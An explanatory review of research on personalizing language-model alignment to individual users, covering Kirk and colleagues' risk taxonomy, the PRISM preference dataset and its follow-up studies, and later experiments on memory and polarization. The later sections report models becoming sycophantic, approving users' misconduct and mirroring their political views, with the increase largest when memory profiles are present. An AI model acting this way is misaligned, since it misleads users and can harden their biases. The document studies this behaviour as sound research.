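# Personalizing AI alignment to individuals: the work of Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues

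## What is personalized alignment, and what could it bring or cost?

Personalized alignment means adapting a language model's outputs to an individual user. Language models are systems trained to predict text, and they underlie chat assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Alignment means steering a model's behavior towards a chosen set of preferences, values or goals. Companies have mostly done this once for everybody, so all users start with the same defaults. With personalized alignment, the defaults differ between users in tone and length, in what the assistant treats as known about the user, and possibly in the moral or political outlook of its answers.

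Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott Hale set out the case for and against personalized alignment in two papers. All four were at the Oxford Internet Institute when they posted the first, a preprint, in March 2023. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) called personalization a likely next step that no widely used assistant had yet taken. A year later, OpenAI was adding a memory feature to ChatGPT, which lets it use details from a user's earlier conversations. The researchers took this change into account when they reworked their argument for the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024). They favor personalization within limits, some set by law and some by the provider. In the institute's announcement, *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Kirk, Hale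 and Vidgen, 2024), Vidgen remarked that personalized models feel like an obvious win, which is true only up to a point.

### The "tyranny of the crowdworker"

The argument starts from a complaint about the usual way developers align models, which is learning from human feedback. People read several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the language model to give more of what the raters liked. The raters therefore influence how the model talks to everyone else.

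Kirk and colleagues estimate that typically fewer than 100 people provide the feedback used to align a language model. They call the result the "tyranny of the crowdworker", a crowdworker being someone paid by the task through an online platform. According to the preprint, five contractors supplied half of the data for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of web search, and about twenty workers supplied 80% of the data for an early Anthropic assistant. Most raters in the field lived in the United States, and many papers gave few details about them. The raters followed detailed guidelines in which the developer had already defined a good answer.

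Kirk and colleagues conclude that companies were already personalizing their models, but to the wrong people. In what they call implicit personalization, a model is fitted to its raters and designers, then given to everyone else as if it were neutral. For example, when asked what a wedding looks like, WebGPT drew on Western and mostly American customs.

The raters are few and unrepresentative, which a company could fix by recruiting more of them from more places. A second problem would remain, because a bigger panel still yields one model, and one set of defaults cannot satisfy everyone when people disagree about religion or politics. OpenAI's own researchers had conceded this about their training method. The case for personalization rests on this second problem, so it depends on how much people differ, which Kirk and colleagues later measured with a dataset called PRISM.

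### How a model adapts to one user

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be a piece of a word). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the words before it:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t\mid w_{<t})$$

Personalized alignment, as Kirk and colleagues define it, adds the user as a further condition:

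$$p(w_t\mid w_{<t},\,U_i)$$

Here $U_i$ stands for user $i$. Two people can type identical words and get different answers. The authors compare this to a bespoke suit. Their definition excludes choosing among ready-made models, each built for some community, which is more like buying off the rack, but they think many of the same benefits and risks apply.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, shows two answers to the same request for help with a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. For a user it has no stored information about, ChatGPT suggests Marina Bay, Chinatown, Little India and the hawker centers, with cocktails as an option. For a user who has mentioned in past chats that they like wildlife photography and quiet dinners and need strong air conditioning, it suggests a bird park and a night safari, ranks hawker centers last, and warns the user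 to check the hotel's cooling.

Nobody is likely to object to that. A question such as whether cannabis should be legal is harder, and it separates three kinds of personalization that the preprint distinguishes:

- Preference personalization changes the form of the answer. One user gets three plain sentences, another a long technical essay.
- Knowledge personalization brings in facts about the user, such as the country whose law applies.
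- Value personalization changes the substance. The answer might give more weight to personal liberty for one user and to public order for another.

Most of the controversy is about the last kind. But in practice the three kinds overlap, because a stored fact about a user, such as which church they attend, can hint at their values.

A system can learn about a user from explicit or implicit signals. Users give explicit signals on purpose, such as written preferences, uploaded documents and ratings of answers. The system infers implicit signals from how someone writes or when they leave the chat. Because implicit signals don't involve a conscious choice by the user, Kirk and colleagues avoid claiming that a personalized model gives people what they would want on reflection; it may only give them what they respond to.

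The simplest technical way to personalize a model is to put instructions in the prompt, so that a note such as "answer briefly, I am a nurse" precedes every question. With retrieval, the system keeps a store of facts about the user, searches it when a question comes in, and adds whatever looks relevant to the prompt. Both methods leave the model itself the same for everyone, and in the formula $U_i$ is just extra words at the start of $w_{<t}$. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on one person's feedback, so that the user's tastes change its numerical weights.

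The risks depend on the method. According to Kirk and colleagues, profiling and invasion of privacy are more likely when a system infers traits implicitly. Explicit ratings take more effort from the user and do more to reinforce selection bias, because the system keeps learning from a sample that its own earlier answers have shaped. The preprint also mentions three problems with fine-tuning: the energy needed to train and store many branches of a model, the difficulty of overseeing them all, and the unsolved question of how someone could enforce a legal right to be forgotten against a neural network. If the personalization is a line of text in a prompt, the user can at least read and delete it. New users are also a problem because there is no data on them yet. One remedy is to borrow data from people who seem similar, which can mean guessing a new user's preferences from age, sex or nationality.

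### What the main assistants do in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. In 2024, ChatGPT's memory relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also compiled notes from the chat history, and the system OpenAI launched in June 2026 builds on it. Users can read and correct a summary of the notes, but OpenAI warns that the summary may be incomplete.

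Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts and saves notes by topic during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. Even then, it doesn't save some details, such as criminal history and immigration status, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Leaving out sensitive subjects by default keeps much of the information that value personalization would need out of memory, though a user can still reveal a political view in the current conversation.

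Google made personalization optional. In January, it announced Personal Intelligence for Gemini in the United States (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). The feature combines a user's instructions and past chats with apps such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube. It is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*. In November, Google began to offer a memory summary that users can edit (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). Two weeks later, it extended the personalization of its AI search mode to Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app (Stein, 2026, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*).

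In their 2023 preprint, Kirk and colleagues mainly had in mind branches of one model, each learning from its user's feedback. The products, as their makers describe them, instead give a shared model stored text about the user, much of it inferred. Zannettou (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, 52% contained psychological insights about the user, and 84% were directly grounded in what users had written. The sample is small, but the study came out before the June 2026 update, so even the older memory seems to have depended less on explicit requests than OpenAI's account suggests. Kirk and colleagues' reasoning implies that products built this way should carry more risk of profiling and lost privacy than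 separate branches would, but require less feedback from users.

### The taxonomy

The main contribution of both papers is a list of the potential benefits and risks of personalization. The 2024 version has twenty entries and pairs benefits with related risks where possible.

| Level | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency: fewer prompts to reach a result | Effort: unpaid work in giving feedback |
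| Individual | Usefulness: answers that fit the user's preferences and knowledge | Dependency: over-reliance and addiction |
| Individual | Respect for values: room for different ethics and ideologies | Bias reinforcement: stronger confirmation and selection biases |
| Individual | User autonomy: choice and control over the model's behavior | Essentialism and profiling: sorting people into categories without consent |
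| Individual | Empathy and companionship: a felt emotional connection | Anthropomorphism: ascribing human traits, unhealthy attachment |
| Individual | | Privacy: more personal data to misuse or leak |
| Society | Inclusion and accessibility: better service for neglected dialects and disabilities | Access disparities: a wider digital divide |
| Society | Diversity and representation: no single worldview takes priority | Polarization: echo chambers, loss of social cohesion |
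| Society | Democratization and participation: more people shape the model | Malicious use: hate speech, fraud, targeted persuasion |
| Society | Labor productivity: gains across the workforce | Labor displacement: automation of jobs |
| Society | | Environmental harms: energy for training, storage and use |

Kirk and colleagues do not rank the table's entries by probability or severity, so a regulator cannot use it to decide whether to worry more about polarization or about electricity. They also do not consider medicine, law and finance separately, though professional rules would change the assessment in those fields. They compiled the list from two earlier catalogs of AI harms, technical studies of feedback learning, and research on older personalized technologies, especially social media and recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or product). Much of the list is argument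 by analogy, and they describe a large part of the preprint's contents as "informed speculation".

The pairing of gains with harms holds up well without data, because in several rows one feature produces both. An assistant that knows a user's projects and habits saves time, and the same knowledge makes it hard to do without. The preprint notes that some harms come from a system that works badly and others from one that works "too well". Dependency is the second kind, so better engineering would make it worse.

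Companionship works in a similar way, but with more steps. Users tend to trust a model that seems to understand them, and that trust makes them more inclined to treat it as a person and confide in it. Kirk and colleagues cite a study in which personalizing a digital assistant raised people's intention to disclose personal information. Such disclosures can feed further personalization, but thieves and manipulative advertisers would want them too. In one of the preprint's few verdicts, Kirk and colleagues say they believe the risks outweigh the benefits for mental health care and emotional support.

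Users who give feedback gain a say in the model, but they also do unpaid work for the company. Most of this work falls on people whose dialect or needs are furthest from the model's defaults, the same people whom greater inclusion is supposed to help. Inexpensive personal AI tutors and medical advisers could narrow the gap between rich and poor, or they could leave the rich with human experts and everyone else with software.

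### Does personalization increase autonomy?

Kirk and colleagues say that autonomy may seem a counter-intuitive benefit of personalized alignment. Most writing on personalized technology concludes that personalization reduces autonomy. Recommender systems and targeted advertising also adapt to people, and critics commonly argue that they do so to steer them. The system learns what holds someone's attention and supplies more of it, and the person has little idea why. Social media users report feeling powerless against such systems.

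Kirk and colleagues reply that personalization gives users more control. With a uniform model, the provider decides how the assistant behaves, and users can only accept that or not use it. If users can set its behavior themselves, they gain real choices and come to regard the tool as "my technology". There is a precedent in content moderation, where some scholars hold that people should decide for themselves what they see, except for the most harmful and illegal material.

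Personalization supports autonomy only where users choose the settings themselves. According to the preprint, the benefit depends on how power is divided between the user and the algorithm, and it arises only with sufficient protection over how companies collect the data, since autonomy requires that people take part without pressure. The shorter passage in the 2024 article omits that condition and mentions control and a sense of ownership together. But a person may feel that an assistant is theirs because it remembers so much, without having chosen any of what it remembers.

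Profiling, the risk on the same row of the table, also affects autonomy. When a system infers that someone is anxious, conservative, or bad with money and answers accordingly, it takes away some of that person's freedom to define who they are. The preprint cites a research system that inferred from the sentence "I miss my mum" that the speaker values benevolence. There is therefore a good case that custom instructions, which users write themselves, increase autonomy. The case is much weaker for notes that a background process compiles, and Zannettou's 96% suggests that most of what ChatGPT had saved was notes of this kind. Letting users inspect and edit the notes reduces the problem, but only for those who check them.

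### From one person's bias to a polarized society

Polarization means that groups move apart in their opinions (ideological polarization) or grow more hostile to each other (affective polarization). Kirk and colleagues mention both ideological separation and a breakdown of social cohesion, without distinguishing them. They describe several steps by which individual chats could lead to a divided society.

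People can only rate answers they have seen. A personalized system moves towards the answers they liked, so the next round of ratings comes from a narrower range. The result is a filter bubble, in which an algorithm limits the information one user sees. Recommender systems have long had this defect.

Confirmation bias adds to the narrowing. Language models already show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user more than is warranted. WebGPT mostly accepted the assumptions built into a question, and Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that models trained on human feedback repeated users' opinions back to them. A model with a memory could in principle mirror the user from the first line of every chat, because it can draw on more than the current conversation.

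Social media users who mostly see posts they agree with overestimate how popular their views are. Echo chambers, settings in which people mostly meet views like their own and hold them more strongly as a result, also make people too trusting of claims from their own side. If enough people are in this position, the authors argue, citizens rarely meet opposing views, misinformation spreads more easily within each camp, and democratic politics suffers.

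The early steps are better supported because sycophancy has been documented in language models themselves, whereas the later steps rely on research about feeds, search engines and online forums. The last step also requires more than reinforcing each person's biases, since an assistant could make everyone surer of what they already thought without moving their opinions further apart. The preprint lists an opposing effect as well. When millions of people consult the same few models, they may all drift towards the models' defaults, making their views more alike. The taxonomy provides no way to tell which effect is larger.

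The analogy with social media is also loose because an assistant writes its own answer, while a feed chooses among other people's posts. The assistant can therefore include the opposing case, even when it has a user's politics on file. Kirk and colleagues allow for this in their discussion of culture, where they write that someone may want a model that shares their reference points and still want a balanced answer that describes other views.

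## How much do people differ in what they want from a model?

In an invented example, two users rate three models out of 100:

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 90 | 70 | 10 |
| User B | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| Average | 50 | 70 | 50 |

A company that must give both users the same model should choose Y. It scores 70 on average, though it is nobody's favorite. If the company gives X to user A and Z to user B, the average rises to 90. For $n$ users, where $r_i(m)$ is user $i$'s rating of model $m$:

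$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_m r_i(m)\;\geq\;\max_m\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(m)$$

The left side is the average rating when everyone gets their own favorite, and the right side is the highest average that one shared model can achieve. Choosing separately for each user can add at most the difference between the two, which is 20 points here. The difference is zero if everyone has the same favorite, no matter how much their other ratings differ.

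The company also has to know which model each user prefers. Suppose it guesses each user's favorite correctly with probability $p$, and otherwise gives them the model they like least. The average rating is then $90p+10(1-p)$, which is higher than 70 only if $p$ is above 0.75. So the case for personalized alignment needs evidence that people's favorites differ and that a system can predict them.

### The PRISM dataset

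For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. They recruited the participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. About 300 each came from the UK and the US, in samples imperfectly matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. The rest came through 33 country-specific studies, which reduced the dominance of Europe and North America but did not eliminate it.

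Participants first filled in a survey in which they described in their own words how an AI should behave and what they value in life, gave demographic details, and used sliders to show how much various qualities of a model matter to them. These are their stated preferences, meaning what they say they want from a model in general.

Each participant then had about six conversations, two of each type. Unguided conversations could be about anything, values conversations were about something important to the participant, and controversy conversations were about something that people around them disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor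 later ones. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. The scores record contextual preferences, meaning how people rate a model's actual answers. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings.

In the survey, nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers. Participants rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Those ratings were close to a bell curve, so many people cared moderately, and smaller groups cared a great deal or hardly at all. Personalizing values for everyone would therefore give many people something they did not ask for. Participants' stated preferences correlated only weakly with how they later judged the same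 qualities in real conversations.

### Topics, rankings and who gets to choose

In the first of three case studies, Kirk and colleagues asked whether different people raise different topics. They sorted the opening messages into 22 topics by similarity of meaning, leaving out the 30% that fitted none. They then estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth changed the probability of raising each topic, holding the conversation type constant. Most identity factors made no detectable difference, but 11% of the identity coefficients were significant at the 1% level, about ten times what chance would produce. For example, women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did, and people in every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did.

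Near-identical messages usually came from a mix of people. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People's ratings still differed when they asked the same question, so the disagreement doesn't come only from asking about different things.

The second study ranked the models using 6,669 conversations, balanced across the three types. The researchers treated each pair of rated answers as a contest and imagined someone moving at random from model to model, more often towards the winners. A model's score is the share of time this person spends at it. Rankings based on samples of 100 people were very unstable near the top. The small open model Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly in unguided chat, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US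 participants, and Mistral-7b rose seven among participants in Africa.

In the third study, the researchers let a small group choose one model for everybody and checked how well it suited everyone else. Some groups were random draws of 10 to 100 people from the US or UK sample. Others had 100 members who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model it rated highest on average. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model. In the US sample, all-male groups chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed groups. All-white groups seemed to choose better models for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but non-white participants were worse off.

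No group could have chosen a model that pleased everyone. The most-chosen model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three other random models, compared with 25% for a model picked at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a single model should not be expected to satisfy a whole population.

### Do different ratings call for different models?

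The other 55% of people do not necessarily have a different lasting favorite. Participants wrote their own questions, so a model could lose because it handled one question badly. Ratings are also noisy. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025 and had them both score and rank four models after the same conversations. Participants ranked their highest-scored model first in only 68.8% of cases. When people's own scores and rankings conflict this often, much of the disagreement between people may not reflect stable differences in taste.

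*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compares the overall model ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous models, with the rankings of 115 individual users. The average correlation was 0.43 under one standard scoring method (Elo) and 0.04 under another (Bradley-Terry). Noise may also explain why individual rankings differed from the overall one, since such a large gap between the two methods suggests that one person's votes are too few to give a reliable ranking.

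Some of the variation in PRISM ratings had little to do with individual taste. Longer answers, numbered lists and a closing question raised scores, while refusals lowered them. If nearly everyone dislikes refusals, the remedy is a better shared model. But the measured style effects explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and the rest could reflect content, personal taste and noise.

Other features of PRISM probably hide differences. The researchers told the models to keep answers under about 50 words, so nobody could show a preference for a long technical essay. All participants were English-speaking online workers, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

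The models are long obsolete, so their rankings no longer matter. The preferences seem to have lasted better, since 92% of the returning participants agreed that their 2023 description of a good AI still applied. No model in the original study was personalized, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people would like a personalized one. But the share of returning participants who asked for personalized guidance in their written descriptions rose from 42% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, and this was the only theme that became significantly more common.

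### How well can a system predict one person's choices?

A reward model predicts people's ratings during training. To test whether knowing the user improves these predictions, researchers hide some of a person's choices and measure how often the model correctly guesses which of two answers that person preferred. Random guessing is right 50% of the time.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built such a test from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They kept requests with room for personal taste and pairs of answers on which several AI judges disagreed. The PRISM part covers 723 users. The largest model they tried, Llama 3.3 70B, gave these results:

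| What the model had to go on | Correct guesses on PRISM |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 54.4% |
| Demographic details | 53.9% |
| Notes imitating ChatGPT's memory | 54.2% |
| Examples of the user's past choices | 57.8% |
| Training on everyone's pooled choices | 63.5% |
| Pooled training plus a written profile of the user | 64.0% |

Past choices added more than three points, while demographics and memory notes added nothing. But when the smallest model was only prompted, it did better with demographics (55.0%) than with examples of past choices or profiles written from them (at most 52.2%). Reward models of the same size trained to learn from past choices scored 55.3% to 58.3%.

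Pooled training helped much more than any information about the user. Three existing personalized reward models scored between 54% and 58%, also below the shared model. The comparison somewhat favors the shared model, because it was trained on data that the filters had removed from the test. But adding a user profile to the shared model raised its score by only half a point, which is within the margin of error. A shared model in *PEBS* (2026) likewise reached 64.0% on people whose ratings were not in its training data.

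One result that seemed to contradict this was affected by a bug. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) learned a small set of scoring rules from all users and gave each user a personal mixture of them. They reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM with fewer than four examples per user, against 62.5% for a shared model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that in the published code the preferred answers were plain text but the rejected ones had stray brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. Bose, Xiong and colleagues confirmed in correspondence that the bug had affected their numbers. With the bug fixed, LoRe only matched the ready-made reward model it had started from.

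Eldagla and colleagues then separated what users share from what is personal. Their reward for user $u$, prompt $x$ and answer $y$ is

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V(\bar{w}+\delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of numbers representing the prompt and answer, $V$ holds the scoring rules, $\bar{w}$ is the mixture everyone shares, and $\delta_u$ is how user $u$ differs from that mixture. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a shared model, and comparing it with the full model shows how much the personal part improves predictions. On Community Alignment, a newer dataset from Meta, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On PRISM, a person's choices were predicted no better by their own fitted preferences than by the fitted preferences of another user chosen at random. For new users with five comparisons each, adding the personal part made predictions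 1.2 points worse.

The method can detect strong individual differences. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, its accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still miss weaker preferences or ones that take a different form. According to *Drift* (2025), PRISM also has at most 50 instances per user, too few to build a reliable reward model for one individual.

### Were the answers too alike?

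Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the answers in PRISM were too similar to reveal some differences in values. Of two people who write that they are struggling with a loss, one might want an answer that draws on their faith and the other a secular answer. If every model gives a secular answer, the ratings won't reveal this difference.

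The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests with answers chosen to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country, people's choices varied widely around the middle. Answers from 21 models clustered at the secular and individualist end, and their English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Some of the variation among people must be due to chance, because each person's position was based on roughly 14 choices across two dimensions.

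Zhang and colleagues also tried to use PRISM to teach models particular values. An AI judge marked which of the original answers better fitted, for example, traditional values, and the researchers trained models on those choices, but the models barely changed. When the researchers instead had one model write four answers reflecting diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the same models without fine-tuning about 70% to 90% of the time.

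They used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, whereas PRISM has one rater per prompt. Similar answers could plausibly explain the weak results on PRISM, but they cannot easily explain why Eldagla and colleagues also found no gain from personalization on Community Alignment. Their test used only 200 users and only English data, so it does not show whether preferences differ more between languages.

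Others have filled the gaps with simulated people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses GPT-4o to play PRISM's participants, with 50 simulated users judging each pair of answers. This is a weak substitute, since GPT-4o in *PRISM-X* picked a participant's favorite model only 40.1% of the time, even after reading their profile and all four of their conversations.

### A blind test with the original participants

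The main experiment in *PRISM-X* tested personalization on the people who had supplied the data. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third also learned a short numerical code for each participant. The fourth was a Llama model with details about the user in its prompt.

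| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a code for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | |
| User details in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from pooled data and required no knowledge of the individual. A company could get that much by recruiting more varied raters. The personal code added a small but statistically significant improvement of about 1.5 points out of 100.

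Answer length explains part of the pattern. The fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, and each extra 100 characters in the first answer raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. After adjustment for length, the model with personal codes kept a significant advantage over the ordinary model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. Personalization may therefore account for more of the gain than the raw ratings indicate.

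The poor result for prompts matters because the main assistants use prompts to personalize, but it may not apply to those assistants. The prompted models wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of why their ratings were lower, and the researchers used small open models with prompts they had not optimized. Prompted models given only demographic details averaged a rating of 52, and those also given a summary of the user's past conversations and ratings averaged 59. The model with personal codes averaged 65.

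Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may already personalize a little, because people who want different things ask different questions. PRISM's topic study only partly supports this, since people of different backgrounds often asked the same thing. A minority could have benefited much more than the average gain of 1.5 points, but a company would need far more ratings per person to find them.

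## Which of the predicted harms have been observed?

Personalized assistants can polarize a society only if they adapt their answers to each user's views, this makes users more extreme or more certain, and it happens to so many people that whole groups move apart. Researchers have good evidence that models adapt, mixed evidence about the effect on users, and very little evidence about society as a whole. They have also tested whether an assistant's memory makes people dependent on it.

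### Do assistants adapt their answers to the user?

The most realistic evidence comes from Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for the questions they would normally ask an AI assistant, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave several models fixed test questions with and without these chat histories, and compared the answers.

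They measured two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive approval of the user, and perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. To test agreement, they adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases where the forum had decided they had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user was at all at fault. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample.

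The models received each student's history either as full conversations or as a memory profile, a summary of the user compiled from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
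| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

With a memory profile, then, Gemini went from finding no fault in 30% of its answers to finding none in about 75%.

Part of the effect didn't depend on information about the user, since sycophancy also rose when the researchers filled the history with unrelated factual conversations, by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. If so, a company could reduce the problem by rewording a prompt. The researchers built the profiles themselves because companies don't offer their memory features to outside developers, so the figures may not apply to the memory in ChatGPT or Gemini.

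The results on politics were weaker. Each student read short policy proposals on ten topics, such as abortion and taxes, and rated how closely they matched their own views on a four-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini had written one version using the student's conversations and one without them. The conversations alone made no significant difference. The match improved only where the model could infer the student's politics. When the student called the inference very accurate, the improvement was a quarter to half a point. The researchers did not test memory profiles on these questions, although profiles had produced the largest increases in the advice test.

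Studies without real users have found larger political shifts. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had 21 models rate their agreement with 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. The prompt described the user as left-wing, as right-wing, or not at all. Without a description, 20 of the 21 models leaned at least slightly left. All 21 shifted towards the described user's politics, and most leaned right when the user was described as right-wing. They shifted most on the economy and security, and least on corruption and democratic institutions. Larger models did not shift more or less than smaller ones.

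These ratings come from an artificial situation in which the prompt contained nothing about the user except a political label. A real memory would hold that label among many notes about work, family and hobbies. A model could also side with the user on a numerical scale and still set out both positions when someone asks about them. La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* that one of the researchers, Zanoni Dias, recommends that users ask for both positions.

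In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play the users in whole conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. It played five characters, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating an ideology. The chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. But the researchers had instructed DeepSeek to win the chatbot over and to stop once it had succeeded or given up. Some of the convergence may therefore have come from persistent argument rather than personalization.

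Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, used ChatGPT's own memory and custom instructions, though again with invented users. They gave the system four typically Republican or Democratic opinions, on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, then asked it eight questions about other subjects in new chats. The answers for the Republican character mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and those for the Democratic character "democracy" and "global". Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. The study used three accounts and did not test the differences in wording statistically, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement, but it does show political views carrying over from one chat to another in a real product.

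A memory may record a user's opinions, or only facts that hint at them. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, using 13 models and 450 policy questions. Some models changed their answers more when the user stated an opinion, others when the prompt only described the kind of voter the user was. An audit that uses stated opinions could therefore miss a model that stereotypes people. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) also found that adaptation to a user's political identity varied substantially between models.

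None of these studies tested the leading assistants of December 2026, and extrapolating from older ones would be risky. GPT 5.1 did not become significantly more sycophantic in the test with real histories, while GPT-5 nano, a small model from the same family, was among the most changeable in the Brazilian study. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a cleaner test for current systems that varies the contents of the memory while keeping the question and the available search results the same.

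### Do people's views harden?

An assistant can agree with people without changing what they think. To find out whether a conversation changes people's opinions, researchers have to measure those opinions before and after it.

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had 811 US adults chat with GPT-4o for up to six minutes about American support for Ukraine. The model was given each person's starting opinion on a seven-point scale. One group got a bot instructed to move them to the midpoint, and the other got a bot instructed to make them feel validated and more confident in their opinion. Walter treats the validating bot as a neutral comparison, but it also behaves much like an assistant that adapts to please its user.

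The gap between liberals and conservatives did not change among people who talked to the validating bot, which is weak evidence against the prediction. Walter had also told the bot to avoid changing anyone's opinion, so the stable gap partly reflects its instructions. Six minutes of conversation on one topic is also very different from months of daily use. People who talked to the validating bot ended up slightly more certain than those who talked to the other bot, but this may be because the other bot made people less certain.

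Other research supports the prediction. Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that sycophantic AI makes people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) lists their study among earlier findings that sycophantic models raise users' confidence. Users may also narrow their own information without the model's help. Jain and colleagues mention a study in which people searched more selectively when they used language models for political explanations.

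Several trials have found that chatbots can reduce polarization. In Walter's experiment, the bot that aimed for the midpoint narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points. A month later, people who had talked to it were still closer to the midpoint than those who had talked to the validating bot. In a second experiment, on immigration, a chatbot did no better than a text with the same arguments.

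In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 US adults in total. Participants whose chatbot argued against their most polarized views held less extreme views afterwards than participants whose chatbot discussed a nonpolitical topic. When the arguing chatbot also asked questions and acknowledged the person's position, participants felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them.

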